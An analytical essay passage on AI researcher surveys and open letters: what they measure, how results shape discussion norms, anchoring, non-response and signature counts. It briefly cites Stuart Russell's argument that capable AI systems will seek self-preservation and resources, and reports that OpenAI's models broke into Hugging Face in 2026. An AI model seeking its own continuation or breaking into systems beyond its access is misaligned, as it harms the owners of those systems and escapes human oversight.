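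The institute can score the 23% when the panelists vote in 2030, but an error could mean that members misjudged AI or that they misjudged each other. It could test what members think their colleagues believe much sooner by asking them to guess the panel's current median year for AGI and comparing the guesses with the panel's answers from the same round. If the median answer were 2050 and most members guessed 2070, the institute would have found pluralistic ignorance about timelines.

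## Using survey results to set norms for discussion

If eight of the ten people in a laboratory privately take a 20-year date for HLMI seriously but none of them mentions it, a published survey could get them to discuss it. Several people who run or cite AI surveys hope for a similar effect. They use the results to argue about which subjects researchers, journalists and officials should be willing to discuss, and the dates don't have to be accurate for that purpose.

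Surveys show that many AI researchers take short timelines and extreme risks seriously, although people have often claimed that nobody working in AI does. This is an argument for discussing both subjects openly, because if many informed people take a subject seriously, others should not treat it as too foolish to discuss.

### The claim that nobody in AI is worried

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on an economics blog, comes close to claiming that no AI researchers worry about AI. It points out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all warned about AI, were not AI researchers. It then turns to "actual AI researchers", starting with Oren Etzioni, who called the popular dystopian vision of AI wrong. Others replied with lists of eminent AI researchers who did worry. One such researcher is enough to disprove the claim,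 but competing lists can't show how common either view is, because each side picks its own names.

A survey can show how widely researchers hold a view. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom say they ran their 2012–13 survey because some people were concerned about superintelligent AI arriving within decades, while others treated the subject as "science fiction". By 2017, many people had the impression that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among researchers. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, wrote that it was hard to tell from voiced opinion whether people were hearing from "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

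In a 2016 survey, AI researchers read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an AI system's goals may not match human values and that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Two-thirds called this problem at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11% thought it already had too much priority.

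These answers show that "nobody" is wrong, but they don't fully back Grace's summary that researchers broadly support both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. A researcher can call a problem moderately important and still think her students should work on something else. The other two-thirds implied roughly this when they rated the problem less valuable to work on.

The 2016 respondents also seem to have been unaware of how divided they were. More than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, although their dates varied enormously. Publishing the spread of answers could correct this mistake even if every date were wrong.

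Grace argues in the 2025 AI Impacts FAQ that the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if nobody in AI were worried. The survey shows that some researchers are worried, so the public doesn't have that reason, even if the answers are "probably not a reliable forecast".

Her reasoning has a consequence for anyone who cites researchers' calm as a comfort. Suppose a journalist gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks a survey is equally likely to find researchers calm or worried. If calm would lower her estimate to 4%, worry has to raise it to 16%, because the two possible results must average out to the estimate she started with:

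0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 10%

Someone who thinks researchers know nothing useful about the risk can consistently ignore both a reassuring survey result and a worrying one, but it would be inconsistent to take reassurance from the first while ignoring the second.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

People disagreed about what the surveys had measured, so the surveys did not settle what the field thought. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers it honors for sustained contributions to AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the wording and the results. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years,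 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never".

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell was among the 54 fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted his answer as evidence that experts were not worried, although Russell had been warning about advanced AI for some time.

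The two surveys differed in almost every respect that could affect the conclusion:

| | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Etzioni, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents dated | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence |
| Form of the answer | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | One of four periods |
| Question about effects on humanity | Yes, from extremely good to extremely bad | None |

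The answer format matters. A hypothetical fellow might think superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years and that, if it does, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. That gives a 3% chance of catastrophe within 25 years, which she considers alarming. On Etzioni's survey she would have to tick "more than 25 years", because she thinks that period is the most likely. His published results would have been the same if all 54 people who chose that answer had agreed with her.

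Dafoe and Russell had a better source for their own claim, but they also overstated what it showed. They report that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", but only "extremely bad" means an existential catastrophe. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

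Etzioni's response of November 2016 was conciliatory. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but he did not withdraw his reading of the poll. He was not against discussing AI risk. Inverse quotes him calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He and his critics disagreed about urgency, and a survey could have helped with that only if it had included a question on how soon work on the risks needed to begin.

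### From "many believe it" to "it should be discussed"

Suppose the surveys are right about what researchers believe. Whether this supports open discussion depends on what the word "deserves" is supposed to mean.

A modest norm would be that a doctoral student who raises short timelines at a seminar should not lose standing for it. A survey supports this norm well, because the main reason for her to lose standing would be that no competent person holds such views, and the survey shows that some researchers do. This only requires the survey to measure what researchers believe, so it holds even if their forecasts are worthless.

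A stronger reading is that the subject should get money, conference sessions and officials' time ahead of other subjects. Counting believers can't establish this, because if respondents who give catastrophe a 10% chance have no insight into its likelihood, their answers are no reason to spend money on it. Someone who argues for priority has to treat the answers as at least weak evidence about the world, which brings back all the problems of the forecast reading. Grace moves between these two readings in the FAQ when she writes that researchers' uncertainty "makes a case for serious investigation of the concern".

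Other advocates argue from the stakes. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), a security company's article on Müller and Bostrom's survey, argues that even an improbable extinction is worth thinking about because nobody gets a second try. It also quotes Müller and Bostrom's conclusion that they know of no compelling reason to expect superintelligence to be good for humanity, and their recommendation to investigate it further. Neither argument depends on a particular share of experts agreeing, and a survey adds only that the people who know the technology have not ruled the danger out.

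Popularity isn't necessary for discussion either. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. A poll of physicists that week would probably have supported Rutherford, and a rule against discussing unpopular ideas would have stopped Szilard from finding colleagues to work with. (The story is weak evidence about AI in particular, since people also remember prophets who were right better than those who were wrong.)

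### The comparison with climate science

Surveys of climate scientists are the best-known attempt to change a public argument by reporting what experts think. In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who answered, 82% said yes. Among the 77 who specialized in climate and published mostly on it, 75 said yes.

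Agreement there rose with expertise, as we would expect if experts were responding to evidence that others knew less well. The ESPAI shows no such pattern. The most-cited respondents and those with the longest careers gave about the same HLMI dates as everyone else. Respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave a somewhat higher risk of extinction, but they agreed with each other no more than the other respondents did.

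The more important difference is that a reader who distrusts a poll of climate scientists can look at temperature records, measurements of ocean heat and the physics of how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation. Thousands of researchers have tested these against each other, and the poll is a summary for people who don't have time to check. There are no corresponding measurements for when HLMI will arrive. Benchmarks record what AI can do now, and researchers disagree about how to infer a date from them.

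Climate scientists agree less when they forecast. In 2024 *The Guardian* asked lead authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change how much warming they expected this century. Of the 380 who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5 degrees Celsius and about 6% thought the world would stay within 1.5. Their answers depended on what they thought governments would do, and climatology gives them no special insight into that. These forecasts are much closer to what the ESPAI asks for, though the climate scientists at least had well-tested models for calculating how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause.

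Dafoe and Russell make a narrower comparison with climate change. They argue that if a threat more than 25 years away doesn't matter, then the catastrophic risks of climate change don't matter either. This is a fair reply to Etzioni's 25-year horizon, but it doesn't show that AI forecasts are as authoritative as climate science.

The two kinds of survey also support different norms. When nearly all specialists agree for reasons that anyone can check, a broadcaster has grounds to deny opponents equal time. In the 2024 ESPAI, by contrast, the middle half of the estimates for human extinction or a similar catastrophe ran from 1% to 25%. An editor who used those answers to exclude either the worried or the unworried would exclude a large part of the field.

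### Asking a question puts it on the agenda

Critics can object that a survey helps to create the concern it reports. The 2016 respondents read Russell's argument before they judged it, and some may not have seen it before. Asking can also change what people do. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993), Vicki Morwitz and colleagues found that people who were asked whether they planned to buy a car were more likely to buy one than people who were not asked. Bourdieu raised a similar objection, but he was concerned with who chooses the questions rather than how the questions affect respondents.

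AI Impacts asks about other risks as well as extinction. According to Grace's FAQ, it asked half of the 2023 respondents about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before first mentioning extinction. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% for AI causing a catastrophe.

Respondents don't control what readers notice. Portfolio calls the figure for extinction or a similar loss of human power the survey's most quoted number, even though far more respondents were seriously concerned about misinformation. Journalists have mostly focused on the extinction figure, although the survey contains material for several agendas.

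### A published date can influence the next one

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median answer of 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45%. Their answers shifted toward the number they had just seen, an effect called anchoring. A published HLMI date could anchor researchers' estimates in the same way, and more understandably, because it seems relevant to the question, unlike the number on the wheel.

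Earlier ESPAI results had an obvious route to later respondents, because the 2023 invitation linked to earlier surveys. Grace mentions the links to show that they did not emphasize extinction, noting that the abstract of the 2016 paper deals entirely with timelines. That abstract also gives the field's expected wait for HLMI, 45 years, so anyone who followed the link saw an answer to the main question before reaching it.

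Suppose that respondents' own expectations average *p* and that they give the last published date *m* a weight of *a*. The new published date would then be

*m*₂ = (1 − *a*) × *p* + *a* × *m*₁

If the last date was 2060, respondents would otherwise say 2040, and *a*, the weight they give the last date, is 0.3, the survey result will be 2046. In the next wave it will be about 2042, even if respondents' views haven't changed again. Anchoring of this kind would make changes in opinion show up late and the field's views look steadier than they are. It can't have been very strong in 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier despite the links in the invitations. AI Impacts could measure the effect by leaving the links out of half of the invitations.

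A researcher who moves her predicted date towards her colleagues' may be acting sensibly, since they could know something she doesn't, but the group loses an independent estimate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border, and let some of them see the others' estimates. The estimates became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate. Averaging removes individual errors only when they are independent, so a widely read survey makes later surveys less useful as forecasts.

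Language models could soon become another channel. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the ESPAI's extinction question. Their median was 10.0%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than researchers gave. The models may have picked up the figure from published discussion of AI risk, but the result doesn't establish its source. They were not simply repeating the 2023 survey, whose median for that question was 5%. Still, a respondent who consults a chatbot before answering will see a number near 10%, and so will many of her colleagues.

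### Expectations move money and careers

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a technology's future affect its development. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente described how researchers promise that something will be possible, funders and firms accept the promise, and it then becomes a requirement the researchers have to meet. The usual example is Moore's law, which began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation about how many components fit on a chip. Chip makers later used it as a schedule, partly because each expected competitors to keep to it.

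A forecast date for HLMI could likewise affect when HLMI arrives. Funders who believe the 2047 date may pay for research that brings HLMI closer, or they may become alarmed and support regulation that delays it. In either case, nobody could score the forecast fairly afterwards. But the ESPAI's separate effect on investment is probably small, because the survey appears every year or two and competes for influence with companies that announce their own targets and spend heavily to meet them.

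Its effect on confidence may be larger. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, 2006) draws on Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which the people who produce knowledge know its weaknesses, while people slightly further away, who use it but didn't produce it, are the most certain of it. Grace and colleagues give two dates, about 70 years apart, for nearly the same event, and warn readers against relying on either. Most articles that cite a date give only the earlier one.

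### Norms that harden

A survey result that makes it safe to voice one opinion can make it harder to voice another. Pillay (2024), writing in *Time* about the 2023 wave, says that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree" on the need to prioritize AI safety research. In fact about 70% wanted it to have more priority than it had, so a researcher among the other 30% would get the false impression from the article that nobody shares her view.

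The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in the 1970s that people who believe they are in the minority stop voicing their view, which makes it look even rarer and silences more of them. She called this the spiral of silence. Later studies have found only a weak average link between how common people think their view is and how willing they are to voice it, but the link could matter more in a field where a few hundred senior people decide on jobs and grants.

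In 2015 the pressure was on people who worried about superintelligence, but by the autumn of 2026 it may have shifted to those who did not. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reports, 30.4% of researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8%, about eight people, found it not at all plausible. If any of those eight keep quiet at conferences, their colleagues miss arguments they ought to hear.

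Reporting the whole spread of answers would help, because the respondents are hard to sort into two camps. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of them considered good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A norm based on these figures would protect someone who defends optimism or pessimism, and would make it odd to demand that anyone choose between them.

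### Researchers who refuse to take part

Some researchers decline to take part in such surveys partly because of the effects the results might have. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link for explaining why, and twelve used it. Two of them wrote that, among other motives, they wanted to avoid helping people campaign for slower development, or drawing attention away from "systemic problems" and towards "long-term" risks.

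Twelve replies out of some 18,000 non-respondents can't show how common this motive is, particularly since people with a complaint are the most likely to explain themselves. Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents had refused on principle. She thinks that figure is too high and that the effect on the results would be small even if it were correct.

The effect on the median could be considerable. In 2023, 15% of those contacted responded, and 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose that 10% of the other 85% had refused on principle and that all of them would have answered below 5%. If they had taken part, the share answering 5% or more would have been

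(0.15 × 58%) / (0.15 + 0.085) = 37%

and the median would have been under 5%. Even if only 3% of non-respondents had been refusers of this kind, the median would have slipped below 5%. These assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to the survey, because some refusers may be quite worried about AI and simply distrust polls. The effect on dates is harder to guess, since a researcher who opposes slowing AI down may well expect HLMI soon.

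### Whether publication changed anyone's mind

According to Grace, the paper on the first wave was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Journalists have used surveys as the norm-setting argument recommends. Portfolio cites the 2024 wave to show that fear of AI is not limited to a few loud insiders, and Sandle cites a later poll to say that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

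It is much harder to tell whether published results have changed researchers' own views or conduct. Support for safety research rose between 2016 and 2024, but AI systems also became more capable, and the ESPAI has no control group of researchers who hadn't heard about its earlier waves.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that such an effect is possible. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 married men in Riyadh. Nearly nine in ten privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure, and 32% of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the other half. Telling people about expert opinion seems to do less. In a 2015 experiment, Sander van der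 Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agreed on human-caused warming. Participants' estimates of that agreement rose by more than ten percentage points, but their own beliefs about the climate moved much less.

AI researchers may not share an error as large and widespread as the one among the men in Riyadh. NLP researchers already guessed almost exactly what share of their colleagues considered an AI catastrophe plausible, so publishing the true figure would have told them little. A more promising mistake to correct is the widespread belief in 2016 that one's own predicted date was close to the typical one, but the survey provides no evidence that publishing the results corrected it.

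Events are a more likely cause of the recent change in what researchers will say in public. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. It dates their return to the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and other developers disclosed similar incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Even before the incidents, Field and colleagues had found that all but two of their interviewees were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, and those two disliked the term. But their interviewees had already engaged with the subject,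 so this is weak evidence about researchers in general.

### A sample and a list of signatures

Open letters can also show that a view is respectable. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies warned that automating AI research could accelerate progress beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200.

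A signature count doesn't measure what share of the field agrees with a letter. The signatories' employers include Google and Meta, where most staff do not build frontier models, so nobody knows whether the 1,200 signatories are half of the relevant people or a twentieth. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been on holiday or worried about her manager's reaction. The growth in signatures doesn't measure a change of opinion either, since the letter was still reaching people who might have signed it a year earlier.

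The letter's signatories also agreed to one carefully chosen text, but for different reasons. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Survey researchers could have asked them separately about the risk, the request and the likely harm from pacing.

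Readers still inferred more than this from the signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the letter showed "unmistakably" that many employees expected AI research to accelerate soon and were terrified of what might follow. But thezvi also praised the wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks, which is a good reason not to infer terror from a signature. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI development, although they had asked only for the means to do so.

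For setting norms, though, a letter has an advantage over an anonymous survey. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A junior engineer who reads that 38% of anonymous researchers are worried doesn't learn whether her superiors are among them, but if she sees OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive on the list of signatories, she knows that she can raise the subject at work and that they know she knows this.

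The same names make it harder to tell whether the signatures reflect private opinion. Once Dario Amodei had signed, an Anthropic employee risked little by adding her name and may have felt more exposed by leaving it off. To find out how many employees agree with the request, the companies could let an outside organization anonymously ask a few hundred randomly chosen research staff, with "disagree" and "no opinion" among the answers. If 400 people replied and few declined, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points.
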